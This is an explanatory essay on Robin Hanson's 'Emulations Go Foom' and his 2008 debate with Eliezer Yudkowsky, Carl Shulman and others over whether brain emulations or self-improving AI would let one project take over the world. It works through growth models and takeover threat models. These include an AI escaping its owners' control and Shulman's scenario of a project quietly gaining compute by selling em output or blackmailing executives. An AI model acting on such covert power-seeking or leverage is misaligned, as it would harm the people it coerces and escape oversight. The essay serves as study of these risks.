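# Robin Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and the dispute over whether brain emulations would let one group take over

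## The 2008 debate and the place of Hanson's post in it

"Emulations Go Foom" is a blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 22 November 2008. Hanson imagines that engineers learn to run human minds on computers. He thinks the first team to do so could not take over the world, because its lead would be short and the whole world economy would speed up instead. The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, during a long argument between the two about how machine intelligence would arrive.

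Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and working for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His main concern was "Friendly" AI, by which he meant a machine whose ultimate goals stay good however powerful it becomes.

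Three terms recur in the dispute. An *em*, short for whole-brain emulation, is a computer model of a specific person's scanned brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. (Hanson's post says "bot"; he suggested "em" in the comments and Yudkowsky adopted it.) *Foom* is self-reinforcing growth in capability that seems very fast to the people watching it. Yudkowsky remarked that humanity is already in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, and that it doesn't seem ridiculously fast to us. A *local takeover* happens when one project, firm or state outgrows the rest of the world and becomes able to rule it. Foom can happen without a local takeover, since an entire economy could speed up together with nobody far ahead.

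*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. On 18 November 2008, Hanson listed what he thought the two agreed on. Machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, its impact would be almost unprecedented, and engineers might create it either by writing the software by hand or by emulating brains. They disagreed modestly about which method would probably succeed first, with Hanson favoring emulation and Yudkowsky favoring hand-coding. They disagreed much more about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

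### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had started on 12 November with a puzzle for investors. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the loop is tight, the tools can all improve quickly for a while, but such bursts usually fade. Hanson counts at most three in human history big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

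Hanson asked readers to imagine that a firm called UberTool asks them for money. It has chosen a promising set of tools and will spend millions using them to improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. It plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince readers that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

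The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. His group built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. But he had understood the importance of the century's most powerful invention in detail, long before almost anyone else, so if such a head start could ever keep growing, his should have. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate only across a large community of builders and users.

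Yudkowsky answered on 26 November that a computer mouse makes it easier to cut and paste text but does not help with the hard part of invention, which is having the idea. He added that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by half a percent, which is too little to notice. He said the result would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world now does.

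That seems a fair limit on what Engelbart's story can prove. It is one case, and it concerns tools that assist researchers, whereas an em would itself be a researcher.

### What lets one competitor win by a lot

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best of several competing firms beats the others, using the race to make the next lawn mower or cell phone as an example. The gap widens if the firms start with unequal resources, if past wins make the next win easier, or if winning and keeping the prize costs much less than the prize is worth. It narrows if the firms need one another's inputs, so that suppliers share in a winner's gains, or if there are enough different niches for every firm to survive.

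Two items on the list matter most for ems. The first is what Hanson calls lumpy design. Results vary more when a product's quality depends more on a few crucial choices and less on many small ones. The second is information leakage, the spread of an innovator's know-how to competitors. Rivals copy more of the leader's work when they can learn more about it. Shared standards help them, because a leaked design is more useful to a firm that already builds things the same way.

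Hanson applies this list to history. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages over their neighbours. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. He said in 2011 that roughly half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory and half from locals copying and interbreeding with them. The pattern is plausible but rests on a handful of cases.

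Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. The important one was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this was why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term.

### Yudkowsky's thesis

Yudkowsky had already set out the idea at greater length in a June 2008 post on the blog. He treats both evolution and human thought as *optimization processes*, which hit very small targets in a very large space of possible designs. He argues that for almost all of history, these processes have stayed the same while their products improved. Cats, for example, did not redesign the evolution that shaped them. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. A mind that could rewrite its own design,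 including the part that does the rewriting, would end this pattern, because it would use each gain in ability to find the next.

The effect of self-improvement depends on *k*, the ratio of each gain to the one before it. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) that speeds itself up by 20% and uses the time saved to look for further speedups. The next round brings the total to 24%, and the one after that to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2. The total can therefore never pass 20% / (1 − 0.2), or 25%, but it would have no limit if *k* reached 1.

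Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction doubled every two minutes when *k* was 1.0006, but would have died away at 0.9994. He therefore predicted that a self-improving AI would either stay more or less flat or improve explosively ("go foom"), with little in between.

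Nobody had measured *k* for a mind, and Yudkowsky concedes that the comparison with uranium is inexact, because a program has to find a new improvement each time. The nearest thing to a test was Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which in the 1980s revised its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It won a championship at a war game, but its progress then stalled. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, the abstract kind of knowledge that solves a whole range of problems at once.

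Hanson objected first that any model of two things that speed each other up will produce infinite growth if it leaves out diminishing returns, whereas in real economies dozens of such loops usually add up to steady exponential growth. But on 7 December he wrote that the main disagreement was about locality. If AI developers share standards and much of their content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead.

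### Why Hanson turned to ems

By 22 November, the two men were arguing about a machine that neither could describe in detail. Hanson moved to ems because, as he says in the first line of the post, they were the AI scenario he understood best. He had been writing about them since 1994. He also expected them sooner than hand-coded AI. Projections he considered reasonable put emulation two to six decades away, while most of the older AI researchers he knew thought hand-coded AI was many decades off.

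Ems also suited Hanson's method because an em has a person's wants and skills, so an economist can reason about its wages, employer and rent much as he would for anybody else. Engineers could copy an em and speed it up long before anyone understood a brain well enough to redesign it, whereas Yudkowsky's self-rewriting AI combines copying and speedup with redesign. Yudkowsky at first meant to reply that ems were just people in silicon and did not amount to a foom, until he saw how much cheaper Hanson expected engineers to make them.

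In a comment under the post, Hanson explained that the scenario assumes ems arrive without any other form of machine intelligence, and that he meant it to explore the need for friendliness in that case. This bears directly on the checklist, because if no project can get far ahead, the world has much less reason to worry about the leading project's goals.

Some readers in the original thread at Overcoming Bias did not accept the assumption. One predicted that ems would have negligible economic value because engineered minds would take the jobs. Another thought Hanson's view was as much of an outlier among futurists and computer scientists as Yudkowsky's was among AI researchers.

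### The ebook and the order of the exchange

Most people now read the post in the free ebook that MIRI released in September 2013. MIRI's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013) lists the contents as the original posts, the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast an AI might improve itself. The book has 62 chapters and more than 700 pages. Hanson's post is chapter 15, and two of his later posts, "Debating Yudkowsky" and "Foom Debate, Again", are chapters 59 and 60. Luke Muehlhauser requested Sotala's summary, chapter 61, in spring 2012, according to LessWrong, and a draft was out that November.

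MIRI employed one of the two disputants, so the ebook's editing is worth checking. The editors made minor updates and corrections, added citations, and printed a selection of comments with links to the originals. They left out a comment that bears directly on leakage. In it, a reader whom Hanson addresses as Tim argued at Overcoming Bias that information technology favours whoever moves first more than most technology does, partly because a firm can keep its program secret on its own server. Hanson asked him for reasons to think the effect especially large here, but the ebook replaces that request with an ellipsis. The editors also give the wrong date for Hanson's "AI Go Foom", which they place on 10 November although it quotes a post of 18 November.

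Not everyone who responded to the book sided fully with one debater. A blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and from many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all.

The argument about brain emulations is scattered among posts on other topics. Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, and the economist James Miller joined Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in it as guests.

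| Date | Chapter | Author and post | Bearing on ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Nov 2008 | 15 | Hanson, "Emulations Go Foom" | The leader's advantage is short |
| 22 Nov | 16 | Shulman, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" | Ems that research ems could carry the leader away |
| 22 Nov | 17 | Miller, "Billion Dollar Bots" | Governments may race once cheap ems are in sight |
| 23 Nov | 19 | Shulman, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" | Ems that cannot pay for their hardware may fight for it |
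| 24 Nov | 21 | Hanson, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" | Owners could avoid revolts without tyranny |
| 27 Nov | 25 | Yudkowsky, "Total Nano Domination" | With fast enough computers, a day's lead might do |
| 27 Nov | 26 | Hanson, "Dreams of Autarky" | Small groups depend on the wider economy |
| 29 Nov | 27 | Hanson, "Total Tech Wars" | Expecting a war over ems could start one |
| 30 Nov | 28 | Yudkowsky, "Singletons Rule OK" | Having the option to rule is separate from using it |
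| 8 Dec | 47 | Yudkowsky, "True Sources of Disagreement" | Hanson's ems are only cheaper humans |

Two more terms come from the post of 30 November. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level, such as a tyrant or a federal world government. Yudkowsky calls a technology *winner-take-all* if it tends to give one local group the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not the group takes it.

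### The debate at Jane Street

Hanson and Yudkowsky met in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and covered much of the same ground. Hanson was content for Yudkowsky to keep working on the danger of a single AI running away, and disputed only how likely it was. But he also volunteered that his own scenario, brain emulation, fitted Yudkowsky's worries much better than the other concrete scenarios did. In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he points out that emulation has a sharp threshold. A model of a brain that is almost right does not work, but once it is right, it works as well as a person does, and its makers can run as many copies as they can pay for.

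The danger of one group taking over depends on which technology is ready last. If computers are already cheap and plentiful when somebody gets the scanning and modelling right, the first working ems can be both fast and numerous. This is called a *hardware overhang*, and Hanson had accepted in 2008 that a group in that position could gain enormous wealth. If computing is ready last, the first ems are expensive and few, and they give their makers no sudden economic power.

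Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson put the chance of such a threshold above 50%. Hanson said it depended on the order in which the technologies arrived. He thought the risky order was relatively unlikely, because computing would probably still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

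## Hanson's scenario of a short lead and a faster world economy

Hanson's post starts with investors. An em has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human wage, after adjusting for speed (an em that thinks twice as fast does two people's work), but exclusive rights to an em that undercuts most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson argues that investors will therefore start estimating their chances well before anyone knows how to build one.

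Hanson thinks society might gain from trying a project with a 1% chance of success once the cost falls to a trillion dollars, but he expects no one to try. Investors would keep only a small part of the gain, and no one could convince a group with that much money, because there are "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around." Once the cost drops below a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. The arithmetic supports this, since a billion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success breaks even on a prize of $100 billion, far less than the trillions on offer. If fifty groups each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time.

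Each group aims first for fidelity, meaning an em that works well enough to hold a conversation. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most projects end within ten years, and other groups learn from their failures. Eventually one project produces an em that is clearly sane and cooperative.

Hanson says the runner-up would be hardly more than a year behind at that point. The gap could be longer if there were many ways to emulate a brain, because rivals who had picked another way would have to retool before they could copy the winner, but he cannot imagine that many ways. He also expects news of even a very expensive em to attract enormous investment to the race. The second point seems stronger than the first, because one person's inability to think of many approaches is weak support for an estimate that the rest of the scenario depends on.

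### From the first em to the first sales

The leader's main job is now to make its em cheaper. Its engineers try many ways to simplify the emulation and check each time that the em stays sane. Hanson expects the first several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to quickly become difficult. A few key insights would bring large gains, but most progress would come from many small improvements.

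Yudkowsky doubted this step. He could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird without understanding flight, but he thought it a much stronger claim that they could make the emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding it. He argued that engineers who could do that to a mind without driving it insane could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings relative to a first em that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. That makes the savings easier to believe, since the engineers would mostly be removing unnecessary detail, although nobody knows how much of a brain's detail is unnecessary.

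Sales would begin when an em costs substantially less than hiring someone from a profession whose members are available to scan. Selling risks more leaks, but Hanson thinks the revenue would be irresistible. The money might also help the seller pull ahead. Adoption could take months or years, because regulators would have to approve the product, the seller would have to learn how to market it, and customers would have to reorganise their work around it.

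Hanson uses these delays to distinguish three races. The first team to emulate a brain may not be the first to sell ems, and the first to sell them may not be the first to reach much lower costs, which bring the largest revenues. The later races depend on managing thousands of small production details and getting along with suppliers, distributors and regulators, and a team that is brilliant at neuroscience may be bad at all of these.

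### Why the leader gets rich and does not rule

Hanson imagines that the winner could still make trillions more than its rivals, enough to make Bill Gates's fortune look small. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But unless there is a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he finds it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over.

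Hanson expects a short lead because information leaks, the same reason he had given for the small leads of early farmers and industrialists. He thinks humans got vastly ahead of other animals mainly because those animals could hardly copy human innovations. Human organisations would develop ems, so he expects the familiar causes of inequality to apply, such as competing standards, marketing and regulation, though he expects much more inequality than computers produced.

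Shulman objected in the comments that companies and armies do keep some secrets for months or years. Hanson replied that he had never denied this, and had said only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project could leak a thousand times more than early humans did and still keep its best methods secret for a year or two.

Hanson expects that once many groups own ems, some will try larger reorganisations of em minds, and others will build the infrastructure for organisations and even cities of sped-up ems. Owners would put the fastest ems on priority work, including improving emulation software and computer chips. Soon the world economy would speed up, and ems and their owners would dominate it. He expects growth then to settle at a faster, steady rate, because innovators make the easiest improvements first. Within a few years, growth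 might jump to an even faster rate or reach its ultimate limits.

### Past growth modes and the guess of a week to a month

Hanson bases the steady rate on his reading of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits estimates of world product since two million B.C. with three exponential curves, one each for hunting, farming and industry. He calls each of these eras a growth mode. The figures below come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, his popular account in IEEE Spectrum, published five months before the post.

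| Era | Doubling time | Doublings so far (to 2008) | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 | about 60 times |
| Next era (Hanson's guess) | a week to a month | – | 60 to 250 times |

Each switch took less time than the old economy had needed to double. Hanson writes that if the next switch resembles the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and two years later it might have grown a millionfold. He adds that if eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next switch is already overdue.

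Hanson's guess of a week to a month does not quite follow from his own factors, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. A bigger problem is that both factors come from only two past transitions. Hanson concedes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but he thinks it would also be foolish to ignore the ones we see.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains the same history without separate growth modes. It argues that growth sped up progressively over ten thousand years because more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Machines that could do people's work might restore the loop. Both accounts allow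 for very fast growth after ems, but they differ on whether the growth rate would then level off, as Hanson expects, or keep rising.

### How cheap copied labour speeds up growth

Hanson argues that no improvement to a single industry could cause such a jump, because each industry is a small part of the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which was under 10% of US output. But a machine that replaces workers would affect nearly everything, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. It takes decades to raise and train a person, whereas a factory can make computers as fast as buyers want them. Computers also get cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and a bigger economy would spend more on improving them.

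The formal version is a paper from the 1990s. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard growth model in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents say how much each input matters. If labour rises by 1%, for example, output rises by α%. Hanson's one addition is to let labour be the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. While computers are expensive nobody buys machine workers, so U is zero and labour grows only as fast as the population. Once a machine worker becomes worth its price, investors buy as many as the economy can use. Output then grows at the rate

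g = (a + α′h + γ′p) / (1 − β − γ′)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers, α′ and γ′ are just α and γ. Afterwards α′ drops to zero and γ′ becomes α + γ, since labour is now something that people buy at computer prices.

Hanson chose cautious numbers: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, technology growth of 1%, and computer prices that halve every two years. Before the switch, the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it gives 45%, so output doubles every 18 months. The numerator rises about fivefold because labour now grows as computer prices fall, instead of with population. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can make more of its own inputs, so growth feeds back more strongly.

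The result is quite sensitive to the inputs. Raising the exponents by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months, while reserving some jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology and computer prices improve with experience in production. In that version, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months if machines take over just enough work to lower labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241. At 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without end. A model this sensitive to a change of 0.001 is not much use for predicting a growth rate. It does show that the levelling-off in Hanson's main result depends on his assumption of diminishing returns, which he says he made partly to rule out runaway growth.

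### Yudkowsky's objection to the black boxes

On 8 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that what bothered him most about this way of thinking was that Hanson treated ems as "little black boxes" that resemble people but cost less to build, teach and run. They "aren't even any faster, let alone smarter." In his description, their price falls with Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computing power for the same money), which the model takes as given, and the only consequence is that the economy doubles more often.

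Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important part. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so in principle someone could run a brain a million times faster. Adding workers is no substitute for that speed. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Adding workers is no substitute for better brain design either. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but four chimpanzees together are not equivalent to one human.

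Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems and had made Moore's Law depend on experience. Both claims are true, but neither applies to the formal result. He discusses fast ems in the post, but the equation only adds up workers. Moore's Law depends on experience in a side calculation, while the 18 months come from a model in which computer prices fall on a fixed schedule.

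The next day Hanson defended black boxes in general. Economists routinely assume that people are identical, live forever and make no mistakes, so to a first approximation they cannot tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He argued that an omission matters only if it misleads. He saw bigger brains and redesigned software as products that firms improve and sell like any other. In his view, the two of them had already been debating how easy these products are to improve and how much an improvement adds to a mind's output.

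### A model that runs to infinity

Yudkowsky had offered a rival model on 5 December, in which progress in computing speed depends on how much time engineers have spent thinking and building. Computing speed s has grown exponentially with calendar time t, so in suitable units s = e^t. But the engineers' brains have always run at the same speed, so the record fits s = e^y equally well, where y is the time the engineers have experienced.

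Now suppose the engineers are ems running on the chips they design. Faster chips give them more experienced time per calendar year, so y grows at the rate s:

dy/dt = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant set by the starting point. Therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The second also takes the engineers 18 months of their own time, but they now live twice as fast, so only nine calendar months pass. The third takes four and a half calendar months, and the whole infinite series adds up to three years.

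Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity, since physics sets limits, and he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic." He meant it to show what a strong feedback loop is. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might shorten the 18-month doubling time by a month. In the model, by contrast, giving ems chips that are six doublings ahead makes progress 64 times faster. Progress can also stall in the model, because if chip designers would have been stuck for ten years, ems are stuck for ten years of their own time. If building and testing limit the rate of progress, the equation has to use the speed of robots and sensors instead of the speed of chips.

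Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it omits what even the simplest growth models usually include. He pointed out that firms like Intel willingly trade a worker's speed against salary and experience, so a model that counts only speed misses a lot. He also thought the specialists who had spent decades testing growth models could best judge which model was sounder. Yudkowsky replied that all their experience was with humans. Each man seems to have found the weak point in the other's mathematics, since Yudkowsky's formula includes only the speed of thinking and Hanson's leaves it out.

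Even if Yudkowsky's equation is right, it does not imply a local takeover. He puts the engineers, the factory workers and all their customers on the same chips, so y is the time a whole civilisation experiences, and the equation includes no leader or follower. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) likewise treats a general speedup like Hanson's as a different thesis from an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than any person build even smarter ones.

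Fast growth makes a short lead matter more. If output doubles monthly, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson's one-year lead starts with the first working em, when ems still cost too much to sell, so it is consistent with monthly doubling if rivals catch up before the fast growth starts.

### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016) expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, and kept its rapid growth. He expects ems within perhaps a century and an economy that may double every few weeks. In the *Introduction*, he puts the doubling time at roughly a month or less and expects growth to come more from rising numbers of ems than from innovation. The era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it.

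Hanson also supports the estimate with a fact about present-day industry, so it depends less on the two historical transitions. Factories and machine shops take roughly one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain, according to a passage quoted in a *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex. The economy grows far more slowly than that because people take decades to reproduce, a limit that ems would remove.

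The book also partly addresses the complaint about speed. In its chapter on *Variations*, the first ems run at about human speed, but most soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences a calendar month as about 83 years, so an economy that doubles monthly seems to ems to grow slowly. The ems are still people, however, and Hanson remains unconvinced by Yudkowsky's argument about smarter minds. He writes that a local intelligence explosion looks to him "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot." The Slate Star Codex reviewer, who greatly admired the book, thought this unfair from someone who expects civilisation to pass from humans to ems within a year or two.

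### Whether ems come first

This scenario assumes that ems arrive before other machines that can do human work. In the book, Hanson relied on informal conversations with AI experts, who told him that in twenty years their fields had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability. At 5% every twenty years, reaching human-level ability would take 400 years, compared with about a century for ems. The reviewer objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers typically expected human-level AI in under fifty years, and had not asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be ready. He added that engineers usually build a working machine before they understand the biology, as they did with aeroplanes and birds.

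The reviewer's doubts have held up much better than the 400-year figure. As of late 2026, AI systems not copied from brains write software and prove theorems, and no one has emulated a human brain or anything close to one. In 2008 Hanson could point to a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation built on that wiring correctly predicted which neurons set off feeding movements. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an em needs, including how each type of cell responds to its inputs, which Hanson had expected would take longest to work out.

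Hanson expected at least 30% of future situations to be usefully informed by his analysis if its assumptions held, and at least 10% whether or not they did. His growth argument depends least on emulations. The machine workers in his equation can be any machines that do human jobs at computer prices, and he wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that very rapid growth requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people. The one-year lead is harder to apply to minds built from scratch, because he based it on how few ways there are to copy a brain, and we can infer little from that about how many ways there are to build a mind.

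Hanson still doubted foom after the success of language models. In March 2023 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that a single self-improving AI was unlikely to escape its owners' control, because too many things, each doubtful on its own, would all have to happen.

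## The argument that the first emulation project would pull away

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". His argument starts from the point where running an em costs less than hiring a skilled person. The project can then scan one of its own engineers, who are among the most useful skilled people, and run copies instead of recruiting. It can also run a copy at high speed to learn a new subject, then duplicate that copy many times. From then on, Shulman argued, the supply of computers limits research, rather than the supply of experts.

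He added that a few thousand people of varying ability must still have been making good progress at this point, since their work made ems cheap. Millions of copies of the best of them, he argued, should make far more progress, even if discoveries are getting harder.

### The feedback model

Shulman put the argument into a small model with three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving em design.
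- h is the amount of computing hardware the project can use.
- e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The number of ems at work is h times e, which is also the number of researcher-years they add per year:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman holds h fixed in the short run. Research makes ems cheaper to run, so e rises with s. He gives no formula for e, although the outcome depends on it.

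Suppose the project has spent 10,000 researcher-years so far and can now run a million ems at human speed. At that rate the ems repeat the project's entire past effort in under four days. Let e grow as some power r of s, and let x be s divided by its starting value. Then, with t in years,

dx/dt = 100 · x^r

| How e grows with s | Time until ems are 1,000 times cheaper to run | The same with ten times the hardware |
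|---|---|---|
| As the square root of s (r = 0.5) | 20 years | 2 years |
| In proportion to s (r = 1) | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| As s to the power 1.5 (r = 1.5) | 6.6 days | 16 hours |

As long as e grows in proportion to s, s doubles every 2.5 days. If e grows as the square root of s, e is 51 times higher after a year, but it rises in a straight line. Its first doubling takes a week, the second two weeks and the third four. If e grows as s to the power 1.5, each doubling is quicker than the last and the model reaches infinity in about a week, much as Yudkowsky's formula for chip designers does.

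Shulman thought the amount of hardware determined whether there would be an explosion. He wrote that steady doubling needs a very specific function e, different for each value of h. He argued that progress would be very slow with much less hardware, and that ten times more would produce "an immediate explosion". But in the equation, ten times the hardware only makes the same events happen ten times sooner, in the same order. When e is proportional to s, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling, and only the doubling time changes. When e grows as the square root of s, no amount of hardware makes the doublings speed up. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on the returns to research, and Shulman's only evidence about those is that human engineers would still be making progress.

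The returns also determine how much a head start matters. Suppose a rival has the same knowledge and hardware but starts a month later and learns nothing from the leader. With square-root returns, the leader's ems are five times as efficient as the rival's on the day the rival starts, but only 9% more efficient by the end of the leader's first year. With proportional returns, the leader's ems stay about 4,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.5, the leader's explosion is over before the rival starts.

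Hanson expected the easy savings to run out quickly, which puts him near the top row of the table. Shulman doubted that they would once ems could work on other kinds of machine intelligence. In the comments under Hanson's post, he asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours of calendar time, then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether such a group, with working brains to experiment on, could fail to write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. Hanson's assumption that ems arrive without other machine intelligence simplifies the scenario, but it doesn't address whether ems could then quickly build it.

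### Tests, teamwork and the supply of computers

The model counts only thinking time as research. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* asked how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for programs to compile, simulations to run or experiments to finish. Faster ems would not necessarily get results from a particle collider sooner. This objection is weaker for em software than for most research, because the main test of a cheaper em is to run it and see whether it stays sane. At a thousand times human speed, a month-long test takes about 45 minutes. But the tests use the same computers as the researchers, and new scanners or chips would still need laboratories and factories.

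The model also assumes that a million ems working for a day achieve as much as one em working for a million days. If, for illustration, a group's contribution grew only as the square root of its size, the million ems would count as a thousand. Even with proportional returns, e would then rise by only about 10% in the first year, instead of doubling in 2.5 days. The project could recover part of the loss by running fewer, faster ems. A thousand of them at a thousand times human speed would count as about 32,000.

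The first project would also need enough computers to run a million ems. Shulman wrote that once ems cost less than high-end wages, a government could immediately run many millions on its country's server farms. But at the break-even point, an em costs as much as the engineer it replaces. If that is $150,000 a year, a million ems cost $150 billion a year. A single firm can now spend on that scale. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A small project would have to get the computers some other way.

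Shulman thought a private project could pull away quietly if no government seized it first. Fast ems could write books, music and computer games, and the project could sell them online through an existing company without saying who made them. It could also anonymously ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time. To prove that it had fast ems, it could produce a long original text on any subject as soon as they asked. It could then promise them "the Moon", or blackmail them. The sales plan is more plausible than the plan to recruit billionaires and executives, since any one of them might reveal it.

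### The quarrel over opportunity cost

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion." A firm that sells ems for more than they cost to run makes a profit, but he saw no reason why wealth should make it better at finding the next improvement, since anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

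The *opportunity cost* of a resource is what it would have earned in its best alternative use. Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000. An owner who assigns it to research gives up $100,000 in rent, and a rival who hires a similar em pays $100,000. The research costs both of them the same, although the owner is richer. Yudkowsky replied that he was not ignoring this cost. He argued that the leaders get their ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage snowballs. Hanson answered that if buying wholesale from yourself were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to do it. He said that conglomerates usually become more efficient when they split up.

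Shulman replied that at first only one project would know how to make a cost-effective em, so its research money would go much further than anyone else's. He also thought selling early would be bad business, because the design would leak and competition would drive down the price. A firm interested only in profit would do better to keep improving its ems in private for a while. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their code secret and sell services that run on it.

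James Miller accepted that the leader could get more out of each dollar, but denied that this gave it a financial advantage. He argued that investors would lend the second firm whatever it needed if they expected it to make a long-term profit. Shulman answered that they would do so only while they trusted the courts to enforce repayment. He argued that a firm in the middle of an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, nobody could force it to repay.

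Hanson's objection is correct for a market in which anyone can rent ems for any purpose, including the design of better ems. No such market exists before the first sale, so a rival cannot hire an em at any price. Even afterwards, an owner who offered a million ems at once would push down the rent, so keeping them for research would mean giving up less income than the going rate suggests. Miller's point still holds for money. But he supposed that the second firm would need a lot of time as well as capital, and investors can supply only the capital. Shulman can therefore still point to a period in which only one project knows the design, and the length of that period depends on how fast the design leaks.

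### Whether ems can improve themselves

Yudkowsky wrote that Shulman had said much of what needed saying, but he classed ems in the "modified-human family" rather than as AI. He expected them to have the usual human troubles. They would resent exploitation, and copies of someone who had seemed nice might all slowly go insane in the same way. He also thought it would be hard to modify their brains without superhuman intelligence. He therefore considered an em economy by itself "just more of the same but faster".

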